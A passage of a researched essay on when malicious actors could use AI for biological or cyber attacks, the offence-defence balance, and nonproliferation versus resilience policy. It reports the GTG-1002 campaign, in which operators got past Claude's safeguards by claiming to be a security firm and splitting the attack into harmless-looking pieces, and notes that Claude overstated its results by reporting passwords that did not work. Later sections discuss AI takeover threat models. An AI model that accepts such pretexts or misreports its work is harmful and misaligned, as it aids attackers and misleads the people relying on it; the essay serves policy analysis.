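o3 was among the models that people could use in Hong and colleagues' trial, and it did not noticeably help them complete the core tasks. That is a reason to doubt that the experts' estimate should have been 1.5 per cent all along. The experts underestimated how soon a model would pass the virology test, but they also seem to have treated passing it as a stronger sign of practical help to attackers than it turned out to be.

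In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak in 2028 after they saw the trial's results and one another's estimates, and the range of their forecasts narrowed. The superforecasters had predicted the trial's results more accurately than the specialists in virology and biosecurity. The forecasters thought an outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. That seems reasonable, because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

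### Computer networks

Evidence about hacking is more direct, because a tester can let the model carry out the attack. Testers can measure progress by how long the tasks a model completes would take a skilled person. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI estimated from METR's results that the length of task models can complete 80 per cent of the time doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, models would go from one-hour tasks to seven-hour tasks in a year. METR's tasks are mostly ordinary software work, but the models of early 2026 also beat the earlier trend on AISI's own cyber tasks.

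The 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network is a harder test because the model has to connect many small successes. Claude Mythos Preview first finished it in three of ten attempts, and a later version finished it in six. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also managed three, so the ability soon existed at more than one company. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six with about 26 to 88 per cent, so the improvement could be luck. However, a model is very unlikely to finish a 32-step attack even once by luck alone.

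The range has no defenders to watch the network or cut off a suspicious machine, so a clumsy model can set off every alarm without being stopped. The testers also made sure that a way through exists, whereas a real network may have none that the model can find. And taking over a corporate network is only part of most plans, since a gang still has to turn its access into money. These omissions all make the test easier than a real operation against a well-defended target, though many organisations are not well defended.

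A real operation had already taken place months before Mythos existed. In September 2025 Anthropic detected the campaign in which GTG-1002, its name for a Chinese state-sponsored group, used Claude against about 30 organisations. The operators told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm and gave it the attack in small pieces that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also overstated its results, for example by reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

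GTG-1002 did not need a model that could finish a long attack by itself, because its people could take over where Claude failed. The threat from a group like this one therefore began before the range results, which are more relevant to attackers who lack such people. It is harder to establish how much GTG-1002 gained from AI. A state-sponsored group could presumably have broken into some of these organisations without Claude, mostly with the same widely available hacking tools. Using Claude probably saved the group staff and time, which would let it attack more targets at once. Anthropic is the only source for this account and could see only what the group did through Claude.

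### How many would try

Many people are willing to break into computers for money, and they adopt whatever works. Very few want to kill thousands of strangers, and most of those who do have chosen simpler methods than a virus. The clearest exception is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

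Aum had nearly everything small groups usually lack. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates its wealth at $0.5 billion to $2 billion in today's money, of which it spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Zhang gives about $69 million for the sarin programme alone. Aum also had trained scientists and its own buildings, and the police largely left it alone for several years. Yet it repeatedly failed to make biological weapons, including anthrax, then gave up and turned to sarin.

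Some of Aum Shinrikyo's failures came from lack of knowledge. The anthrax it sprayed over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993 was a vaccine strain, practically harmless to people, and its attempts with botulinum toxin had no known effect. Other failures had more to do with how the group worked. It gave important jobs to loyal members whether or not they were the most competent, and it prepared the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid. The sarin was impure, and the attackers released it by poking plastic bags with umbrellas.

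An AI model could have helped with the first kind of problem. Aum's biologists could probably have used it to learn that they had the wrong strain, and perhaps to find out why a batch had failed. It would have helped less with the haste or the favouritism, although a leader who won't hear bad news from his followers might accept it from a machine. Of Zhang's six attributes, Aum had plenty of money, organisation, infrastructure and time, but was short of domain knowledge, the attribute language models supply most easily. A similar group today would probably gain more from AI than a lone attacker, who also lacks most of the other attributes.

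Such groups are rare, and judging by past attacks, they have little reason to copy Aum instead of choosing a conventional attack. Al-Qaeda spent roughly $900,000 in today's money on the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. That is about $300 for each person killed, while Aum spent around $5 million. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in western Europe in which nearly all the plotters spent less than $50,000. AI could change this if it made biological weapons much cheaper and more reliable. The number of people who try might then grow along with the number who are able, so the small number of past attempts may be a poor guide to future ones.

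Righetti has estimated how many "lone wolves" would try this. He defines them as individuals and groups of up to five people who act without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. Of every million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology who could make a virus, he estimates that about 0.3 would try in a given year. For graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who could do it, his estimate is 0.03 per million, which he doubles in the scenario where AI coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning of the attack. At these rates, an attempt in any one year would be likely only if a very large number of people were capable of it.

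Most people who try would also give up early. Righetti estimates that, of the people willing to spend a month on it, about 32 per cent would continue for three months and 8 per cent for a year. Yet the forecasters he surveyed thought a science graduate would have only a 0.8 per cent chance of success after three months of effort, and about 7 per cent after a year. So an AI system that helps only the most patient attackers would make little difference. To make a large difference, it would have to enable a novice to finish the work within three to six months.

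Righetti combines these estimates to get a yearly probability of 0.15 per cent that a lone wolf causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. With AI coaching and no new defences, the probability rises to 1.0 per cent. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work gave medians of 0.1 and 0.6 per cent. His range for the second scenario runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent, so his central estimate of 1.0 per cent deserves little weight by itself.

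The scenario assumes that AI enables a further 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Hong and colleagues' main result provides no evidence that 2025 models could do this, but the trial was too small to rule it out. At the top of their 95 per cent range, AI would make people 2.62 times as likely to complete the core tasks. That would raise the internet group's completion rate from 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent, a gain of just over 10 points.

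Righetti's estimate understates the total risk from biological attacks because it leaves out groups like Aum, for which AI might matter most. But its higher figure could overstate the risk, since it applies only if AI reaches the coaching thresholds and nobody responds with better defences. Righetti is also an author of both the trial and the Williams study, so agreement among the three is weaker support than agreement among separate teams would be.

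For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put a broader question to a much larger group, surveying 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the others' anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. Those who rated weapons and cyberattacks gave, on average, a 21 per cent chance that this category would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The average fell to 12 per cent with "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk, which the experts had to imagine for themselves. About 27 per cent of the experts named weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, more than named any other category.

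A 21 per cent chance over five years is about 4.6 per cent a year, roughly three times the higher figure from Williams and colleagues. Much of the gap comes from differences in the question asked. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable harm to society. Their category included states that use autonomous weapons as well as individuals who misuse a chatbot. A computer worm that did ten times the damage of the one built with stolen US government tools in 2017 would qualify even if it killed nobody.

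The choice of experts probably raised the figure too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than their peers, and that each expert rated only the risks in their own field. In earlier research, specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. The 21 per cent is good evidence that many specialists take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence of how often such a catastrophe would happen. It also can't be divided into separate probabilities for states, gangs and lone attackers.

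### From evidence to dates

An observed attack gives the firmest date. GTG-1002 had used AI to do most of the work of real intrusions by September 2025, so for that actor and that ability the threat date had already passed:

*T*(GTG-1002, AI-assisted intrusion) ≤ September 2025

The true date may be earlier, because the group could have used AI before Anthropic noticed, or used a model that nobody was monitoring. The incident also does not show when a gang without the group's skills could become a threat.

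A test range shows only when a model first has an ability, such as finishing the 32-step attack. To estimate when a gang could become a threat, a forecaster has to add the time until the gang can obtain such a model, which may be only a few months if it waits for an open-weight one, and perhaps more time until the model can cope with defenders who fight back. A group that needs less than the full ability could become a threat before any model demonstrates it on the range, as GTG-1002 did.

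Trials with real people come closer to showing what an attacker could do, but the models they test are always old by the time the results are published. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Their result suggests that the threat date had not arrived by the summer of 2025 for an untrained person working alone with a chat model for about a month. This conclusion is only likely, because the trial was so small. A larger trial with current models would be far more useful than another survey about the old ones.

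Surveys are the hardest to turn into a threat date. An expert who puts the chance of an epidemic at 0.3 per cent might think hardly anybody could cause one, or that many people could but hardly anybody would try. These beliefs imply very different threat dates, and only a survey with separate questions about ability and willingness, such as Righetti's, can distinguish them.

The absence of attacks is ambiguous in the same way. If AI coaching raised the yearly chance of a lone-wolf epidemic to 1 per cent, there would still be a 90 per cent chance of ten years without one. The threat date for biological attacks could therefore pass long before anybody noticed. So many people are constantly attempting computer attacks that a new ability will probably show up in real incidents soon after criminals get it.

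## Whether general AI comes first, and whether it would protect against later attackers

How much it matters when attackers gain a capability depends partly on what else exists by then. Suppose a gang becomes able, in 2030, to black out a country. If a responsible developer already has general AI, its systems might find and repair the grid's weaknesses before the gang exploits them. Otherwise the grid's operators will have to defend it with weaker tools.

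### Three orders of arrival

Dangerous systems with a narrow objective could arrive before general AI, at about the same time, or some years after a few developers have it. The order can vary by harm and by attacker.

The dangerous systems come before general AI if the attacker lacks only a few abilities, AI gains those abilities early, and general AI is difficult to build. This has already happened in hacking for at least one attacker. GTG-1002 was using Claude to break into organisations in September 2025, when few people thought general AI existed.

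*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that synthetic biology might one day let anyone cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that an aligned superintelligence could prevent this if it existed in time. But the paper also guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe itself, and that each further year of alignment research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. If these guesses are right, hurrying reduces the total risk only if waiting a year adds more than about one percentage point of existential risk from everything else.

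Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes add about 0.0001 per cent a year on the paper's figures. Malicious actors presumably add more, but the published estimates are far below the threshold. Righetti's higher figure for lone wolves is also 1 per cent a year, but it covers epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people, and nearly all of those would fall far short of ending humanity. The paper's own numbers are rough guesses, but they are weak grounds for rushing to build general AI to protect against attackers.

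General AI and malicious actors' narrow harmful systems would arrive at about the same time if the harm required nearly all the abilities of general AI and those abilities spread within months. A takeover against organised resistance probably requires that much ability. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag the leading models by about four months, which makes near-simultaneous arrival more likely than if attackers had to train their own models.

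The dangerous systems would come years after general AI only if attackers could not manage with a weaker model, the model they needed was expensive to train, and its developers kept it from being released or stolen. These conditions may hold for an untrained person who wants to make a pathogen. This order gives defenders the most time to use general AI before they face the attacker.

### How many able actors it takes

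In *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020), Asya Bergal, then at the research group AI Impacts, considered what would happen if a very large number of people could build unsafe general AI before anyone could build a safe version. She thought this especially likely under four conditions:

- safe general AI is much harder to build than unsafe general AI;
- software holds back progress more than computing power does;
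- the computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe general AI needs only a fairly direct extension of existing methods;
- organisations can't keep their software secret for long, so nobody gets far ahead.

The last condition seems roughly true in 2026, at least while companies keep releasing models nearly as good as the leading ones. The second looks doubtful because the cost of training a leading model has risen so much. Bergal's scenario doesn't require malice, since someone could build an unsafe system to make money or because they wrongly believed it was safe.

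In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a few actors would be able to build general AI before many could, and that the first one would settle matters quickly. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that if each able actor had a probability of 0.01 of building it, about 100 able actors would be needed. When *n* actors decide independently and each has probability *p*, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

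1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each actor has a 1 per cent chance of going ahead (*p* = 0.01), the chance that at least one does is 50 per cent with 69 actors, 63 per cent with 100 and 90 per cent with 230. Shah's figure of 100 is therefore roughly the number at which it becomes likely that somebody goes ahead.

Lukas Gloor doubted the 1 per cent figure. It is certainly much too high for mass murder, since Righetti estimates that fewer than one in a million capable biologists would attempt an attack in a given year. It is more plausible for ambitious companies that underestimate the danger, and could easily be too low for them.

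How much this matters depends on how fast able actors multiply. Yudkowsky claimed in 2022, in *AGI Ruin*, that five other actors would be able to destroy the world two years after the leader could. He gave no calculation, but going from one actor to six in two years means growth of about 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, the chance that somebody had gone ahead would reach 50 per cent at these times:

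| Chance that each able actor goes ahead | Able actors needed | Years after the first actor is able |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 7 | 2.2 |
| 1 per cent | 69 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 per cent | 693 | 7.3 |

Estimates of *p* that differ by a factor of 100 give dates only about five years apart. The growth rate of the number of able actors matters more. If that number grew tenfold a year instead, it would reach 69 in less than two years, and a company could create thousands of able actors in a day by releasing the model's weights.

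Another commenter, SoerenMind, pointed out that there would be cheaper, slightly weaker systems below the best one. This follows from the performance effect, by which a fixed budget buys a better model each year. Counting only the actors who can build the best system may therefore be a mistake. If a somewhat weaker system is good enough to cause the disaster, the relevant number is how many actors can afford that one, and it may already be large when only one company can afford the best. Kokotajlo's few actors would then be the few with general AI, while many others would already have something nearly as dangerous.

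The formula also assumes that actors decide independently. In practice they would read the same research and often reach the same conclusion about whether a system was safe. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a mistaken safety result convinces people. If it does, each actor has a 10 per cent chance of building the system, and if it doesn't, nobody builds it. Each actor's overall chance is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 100 actors builds it falls from 63 per cent to 10, and adding more actors can never raise it above 10. If the mistake does happen, though, about ten of the 100 will build the system.

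Rivalry has the opposite effect, because an actor who expects a competitor to go ahead may do the same. If competition among 100 actors raised each one's chance of going ahead from 1 to 2 per cent, the chance that at least one would do so would rise from 63 to 87 per cent.

Moderate differences among the actors hardly change the result. If ten of the 100 have a 9.1 per cent chance of doing it and the other 90 have a 0.1 per cent chance, the average is still 1 per cent, and the chance that somebody does it is 65 per cent. But if 99 would never do it and one certainly would, the average is also 1 per cent and the disaster is certain. In that case the average is of little use to a planner, and the date depends on when the one committed actor becomes able to do it.

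That actor may well be among the last to gain the ability. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today is probably highly educated, with a stable personality and a promising career to lose. Amodei worries that AI will break this link by giving a "disturbed loner" the abilities of a virologist. Suppose the first ten able actors each have a 0.1 per cent chance of going ahead and the next 90 each have a 1.1 per cent chance. When only the first ten are able, the overall chance is 1 per cent, compared with nearly 10 per cent if everyone had the same *p*. By the time all 100 are able, it is 63 per cent, as before. A few years without an attack while only large companies have a dangerous ability would therefore be weak evidence about what happens once others get it.

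### Whether the first systems could stop the later ones

Bergal also mentioned a scenario in which the first general AI is safe but can't protect people from later unsafe systems. Whether this would happen is the main dispute between people who expect the first general AI to determine the outcome and people who don't.

Yudkowsky thinks the first group to build powerful AI would have to carry out a "pivotal act", such as destroying all the world's advanced AI chips, to prevent anyone else from building dangerous AI. If all the powerful actors merely refrained from building it, he argues, they would only delay the disaster, because weaker and weaker actors would become able to build it unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere. Building a weak, safe system wouldn't help either, since somebody else would soon build a strong one. He doesn't recommend destroying the chips, but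 uses the example to show how much power is needed. In his view, any AI capable of such an act is too powerful for its limits alone to make it safe.

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even if good systems existed before bad ones, in many scenarios they would fail to stop them because attack is easier than defence, people wouldn't trust the good systems enough to let them act, and defenders would lack resources. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this. The remaining options are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building general AI, or relying on friendly systems that their operators can't overrule.

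The law would also limit defenders. otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, compare a defensive AI to the organisations that already protect people. If it worked like a private security firm, it could defend its clients' computers but do little on anyone else's. If it worked like the police, it could act only within its own country, and only after someone had broken a law. If it were part of an army, it could act abroad, but the other country might treat this as an act of war. A hostile AI could meanwhile steal money, take over other people's servers and hire unwitting helpers.

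They also use the term "single domain theorem" for the fact that an attacker needs only one route that works. Several imperfect defences can be strong together if an attack has to get through all of them. Three independent layers that each stop 90 per cent of attacks let through one in a thousand. But another route with only one such layer lets through one in ten, so a sensible attacker will use that route.

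Seth Herd has asked whether people would die even if they solved alignment. In a comment, he concludes that stopping the spread of general AI, or a benevolent takeover, is probably the only strategy that could work for long. He assumes that every general AI does what its operator tells it to. If progress is fairly slow, the first such system can't simply disable all rival projects. Its owners would have to sabotage them by hacking and then monitor the world to prevent new ones. They might not dare to try, because this could fail or start a nuclear war. So the systems spread, and eventually somebody tells one to hide, build its own factories, improve itself and attack when it is ready. Because the first to attack probably wins, everyone else also has a reason to attack early.

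The argument seems to contradict itself. If whoever attacks first wins, the first owner of general AI could have won by attacking. If nobody can stop others from building new systems, a later attacker can't stop them either. The contradiction may be partly resolved by a difference in what the two are willing to do. A government that could stop its rivals only by killing millions might well decide not to, while a later attacker might accept those deaths. But this works only if the attacker can win. If several large powers still had working general AI after his attack, he might have killed many people without gaining control of anything.

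Even on this view, people might survive for a while if only a handful of governments had such systems. Under the formula, if five governments each had an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking in any given year, an attack would become more likely than not after about 14 years. The nine nuclear powers have avoided nuclear war with each other for longer than that, so either their yearly chance has been lower or they have been lucky.

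### What defenders have on their side

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky by Christiano, whose work on human feedback helped make ChatGPT possible, argues that defenders don't need a single decisive act because aligned systems can reduce the danger in many smaller ways. They can speed up alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up the "free energy" that a hostile AI might use to grow explosively, such as unsecured computers or profitable businesses that nobody has started. Christiano also expects that by the time any AI could easily overpower humanity, slightly weaker ones would already have transformed research, so the stronger AI wouldn't face today's defences.

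This argument is a good reply to the scenario in which a hostile AI starts on one server and grows until nobody can stop it, but it is less reassuring about an attacker who doesn't need to grow. Someone who releases a contagious pathogen, for example, doesn't have to compete for computers or customers. otto.barten and Martin add that law-abiding systems can't take opportunities that depend on crime, so some opportunities would always remain.

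Defenders would usually have far more resources than attackers. A large developer or government could run many more copies of its systems than a gang could. It would also have legal access to money, staff and cooperation from the authorities, and people would be more likely to believe its warnings. These advantages could easily matter more than an attacker's freedom to break the law if the attacker has to win a long contest.

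It is less clear how much being ahead helps. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputed *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AI kills humanity with a biological weapon. He argued that if the world's strongest AI could cover the land with factories by 2030, the second strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) answered that a six-month lead would probably be too large for the weaker side to overcome. Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seemed fine, since both the defences and the takeover would take years of construction.

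In that debate, the hostile AI was ahead. If a malicious actor comes later, the defenders are ahead, so each argument now favors the opposite side. Kokotajlo's view implies that developers with aligned general AI should be able to beat an attacker who is six months behind them. Davidson's implies that six months will be too short to equip many buildings with defenses before the attacker is ready. Davidson seems right about anything that people have to manufacture and install. Kokotajlo's view fits software better, because a company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day.

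People also have to build the defences before they need them. Yudkowsky, commenting on the same post, asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had induced, and why nobody had built one beforehand. His complaint is fair, because companies often have little reason to pay for protection against a harm that hasn't happened yet. But Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is at least one recent counterexample, because it gave some organisations a head start on repairs.

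### The offence-defence balance

The usual term for what is at stake here is the offence-defence balance, which is how costly it is to attack successfully compared with preventing or absorbing the attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, measure it as

*R*(*D*) = *D* / *A*(*D*)

where *D* is what the defender spends and *A*(*D*) is the least an attacker must spend to expect a chosen level of success. If a hospital spends $10 million on security and a gang can break in for $2 million, the ratio is 5. A higher ratio means an easier attack. The ratio can change as both sides spend more, so even one kind of attack need not have a fixed balance.

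Garfinkel and Dafoe find that more investment often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 serious flaws, that the attacker and the defender each independently find the same share of them, and that the defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that he has at least one |
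|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 9 | Over 99 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 25 | Over 99 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 9 | Over 99 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.1 | 10 per cent |

As AI improves, both sides find more flaws and move down the table. The attacker does best in the middle rows and loses his advantage only when the defender has found nearly every flaw. War on the Rocks also argues that in the long run the defender leaves nothing to exploit. But that could take years, and the example ignores flaws in new code and the many organisations that install patches late or never. The "Black October" burst of disclosures may mean that AI is now finding flaws fast enough that the middle rows describe the present.

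History is only a weak guide to the future balance between attack and defense. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok relied partly on a graph of war deaths per person that shows no clear long-run trend. A commenter pointed out that the graph has a logarithmic scale, which makes changes of several orders of magnitude look small. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths don't measure the balance. When attack gets easier, countries may make peace or deter each other, so deaths may fall.

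### Computer networks

Researchers disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cyber conflict. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments for each side and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer.

*Deception and Detection*, an article in the journal International Security, argues that defenders have the advantage because AI is good at the pattern recognition they need and bad at the creative deception attackers need. The claim about attackers looks weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Attackers may not need much creativity if they can try many ordinary ideas quickly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that defenders could gain more than attackers if AI reliably took over tasks that now overwhelm defenders and if they kept up with new methods of attack, but it considers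 this far from guaranteed.

The opposing case is partly that defenders may have to spend more than attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, notes that the most powerful AI abilities increasingly take a lot of computation to run. A defender has to protect everything, while an attacker can examine just one part closely. For example, if a thorough search for flaws costs $1,000 per program, a company with 10,000 programs would have to spend $10 million to search them all, while a gang could search ten of them for $10,000.

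That comparison understates the advantages of defenders who use the same software as everyone else. A software maker can search a program for flaws once and send the repair to all its customers, so each customer's share of the cost may be tiny. This doesn't help with unusual programs that a company wrote for itself, or with old machines that nobody can update without shutting down a factory or a hospital ward. Defenders with general AI would therefore probably protect popular, well-maintained software well, and attackers would move to neglected systems.

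### Biology

otto.barten and Martin rate computer networks as moderately favourable to attackers and biology as strongly favourable. They call these ratings speculative and wrote part of their post with AI, so the ratings aren't strong evidence by themselves. But Amodei also thinks that biology is the hardest area to defend and that people should have limited expectations of biological defences.

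A pathogen can spread faster than vaccines and masks because it copies itself, while they have to reach people one by one. An outbreak that starts with 100 infected people and doubles every four days reaches about 100,000 after 40 days. General AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test, manufacture and inject it. Software defenders can distribute a repair without a comparable delay once they have written it, provided that customers install it.

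Defenders have one advantage in biology that they lack in computing, because they don't have to block every infection. If each infected person would normally infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once defences prevent more than two-thirds of those infections. Filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps that worked only moderately well could therefore stop an epidemic if enough buildings had them. The required share rises to 90 per cent for a pathogen that spreads to ten others, and an attacker might choose one that spreads in a way that filters don't prevent. Defences can also make it harder to obtain a pathogen. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order fulfilled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu, so these defences could improve a lot without general AI.

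Better defences can make some attackers more willing to attack. The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* describes a hypothetical country that builds impenetrable walls against an invading neighbour. A second neighbour has a contagious biological weapon that it has never used, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls would keep the disease inside the country, so the second neighbour can now attack. Real borders wouldn't contain a disease so completely, but a state that had protected its own population with filters and vaccines might likewise be more willing to release a pathogen abroad. The same defences would only help against a lone attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible, because he has no population to protect.

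## How estimates of the threat date are used in planning

Defences have to be ready before an attack, so planners have to decide when to start building them without knowing the threat date. People are left exposed if the work starts too late, but starting early can waste money. Some precautions, such as keeping a capable model off the market, also deprive legitimate users of a useful tool.

### The adaptation buffer

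Toner's adaptation buffer is the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous ability and its wide availability:

*B* = *T*(wide availability) − *T*(clear forecast)

She gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers and governments can delay its end, for example by keeping a new model private for some months before anybody releases an open equivalent. Researchers can make it start earlier by forecasting better, and she praises AI companies for testing how much their models help people with biological work. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that some of its tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of this. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial that summer found little sign of such help, so if the forecast turns out to be right, it gave defenders some time.

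Toner's idea of a buffer suits attackers who wait for someone else to release a model, as terrorists and criminals mostly do. If a state steals a model, the buffer could end before defenders know it has begun.

For cybersecurity, she suggests teaching the operators of critical infrastructure what threats to expect, building the abilities of the newest models into defensive software before those abilities spread, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, preparing factories to make vaccines quickly, stockpiling masks and monitoring disease. She offers these ideas only as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

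The buffer has to end eventually because a given AI ability gets cheaper to build over time. Toner therefore separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed ability. Limiting who can build the best AI involves only the few organisations that can afford the largest computing clusters, while keeping novices from getting help to hack a power grid involves everyone who can afford a good enough model, a group that grows every year. If training such a model takes 10,000 chips at first and the requirement falls tenfold a year, it takes ten chips after three years. Export controls might stop a rival from collecting 10,000 advanced chips, but they won't stop someone from acquiring ten. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon took less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

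She doesn't promise that defenders will finish in time. Several threats could arrive at once, or power grid operators could be very slow to change. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer almost as soon as it began.

### Nonproliferation or resilience

Toner was arguing against Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, who want states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states in much the way they keep fissile material away from them. Their strategy has three parts:

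- Compute security means knowing where every high-end AI chip is, through licences, inspections and chips that can report their location.
- Information security means protecting model weights and research ideas from theft.
- AI security means safeguards on the models that companies offer, such as filters, refusals and checks on who the customer is.

They aim only to stop well-funded terrorists and insiders who want to leak a model. They don't try to keep out the best intelligence services, because they think that could take years of extreme effort and would make American companies lose many of their Chinese researchers. The most important proposal for stopping attackers who would download a model is an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

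Their main reason is that they think attackers have the advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure. For example, an attacker who switched large numbers of digital thermostats on and off together could burn out transformers that take years to replace. If attackers do have the advantage, wide release does more harm than good.

Toner answers that keeping a given ability from spreading would become more invasive and less effective every year. She read the three men as wanting to do so indefinitely, but the April 2025 version of their paper calls nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and presents it as a way to gain time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. That is close to her own view. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about chips. She is probably right that tracking chips can't stop someone from running one copy of a small model, but it might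 still prevent operations as large as the one against Hugging Face.

Detection has a similar limit. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily. But Michael O'Hanlon, in a reply to Chan's essay on non-state actors, says that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive footprints that make other arms control workable. A satellite can find a data centre that draws as much power as a town, but not a rack of servers in a warehouse. As training costs fall, harmful systems that once needed such a data centre could be trained on the rack.

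Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further than Toner in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks governments may need extraordinary measures because AI gains dangerous abilities that its developers did not expect. (Such abilities also shorten the buffer, since nobody forecasts them.) Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies instead of the criminals responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and that the public is at most a few months behind the best models. A government that wanted to stop the spread would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps control what researchers publish, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat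 all of these controls.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Fuzzers, which are programs that search for software flaws by feeding in strange inputs, have been far better than people at finding flaws for years. Anyone could download them, yet they became mainly tools of defence. This precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because a person still had to turn a fuzzer's discovery into an attack, whereas Claude Mythos Preview wrote working exploits itself. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that 15-year-olds could at one time bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk.

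The "few months" estimate is the delay under present policy, and ending open-weight releases could extend it to a year or more. But several leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so ending these releases would require an agreement between rivals as well as the controls that Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

Resilience needs legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of utilities and hospitals to do the work, while a president can restrict one company with an order. Advocates of resilience acknowledge this difficulty and think it explains why governments have invested so little in resilience. A planner who agrees can't assume that the defences will be ready when the buffer ends. That is a reason to want a longer buffer, though the extra time helps only if people use it to prepare.

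### Choosing defences

Someone who has decided to build defences must also choose which ones to build. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) divide the path to a disaster into five steps: somebody develops an ability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on AI act on the first two steps, and what they call adaptation acts on the other three. The term is an analogy with climate policy, where people cut emissions but also build sea walls. The right-hand column below is an addition to their scheme.

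| Where the measure acts | Example for an attack on a power grid | Useful if no AI-assisted attack comes? |
|---|---|---|
| Development and spread | Withholding a model that is good at hacking | No, and people lose the model's other uses |
| Avoidance: fewer people try | Agreements between countries to trace and prosecute attackers | Yes, against ordinary cybercrime |
| Defence: fewer attempts succeed | AI tools that find and repair software flaws | Yes, against less capable hackers |
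| Remedy: success does less damage | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | Yes, after storms and breakdowns |

Halving the number of attempts, their success rate and the damage from each success cuts expected harm by seven-eighths. A single measure would have to stop seven in eight attacks to achieve the same reduction, which would be difficult for most kinds of attack.

The framework doesn't show which measures are worth the money, and Bernardi and colleagues say they aren't judging the merits of their examples. They recommend a cycle in which people assess a risk, compare possible responses, carry out the best ones and measure whether they worked. This can be slow, as when governments took decades to do much about smoking after researchers had established that it was harmful. Remedies have an advantage when the threat date is uncertain, because they can work whatever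 caused the harm. For example, a hospital's generator works no matter who cut the power or how.

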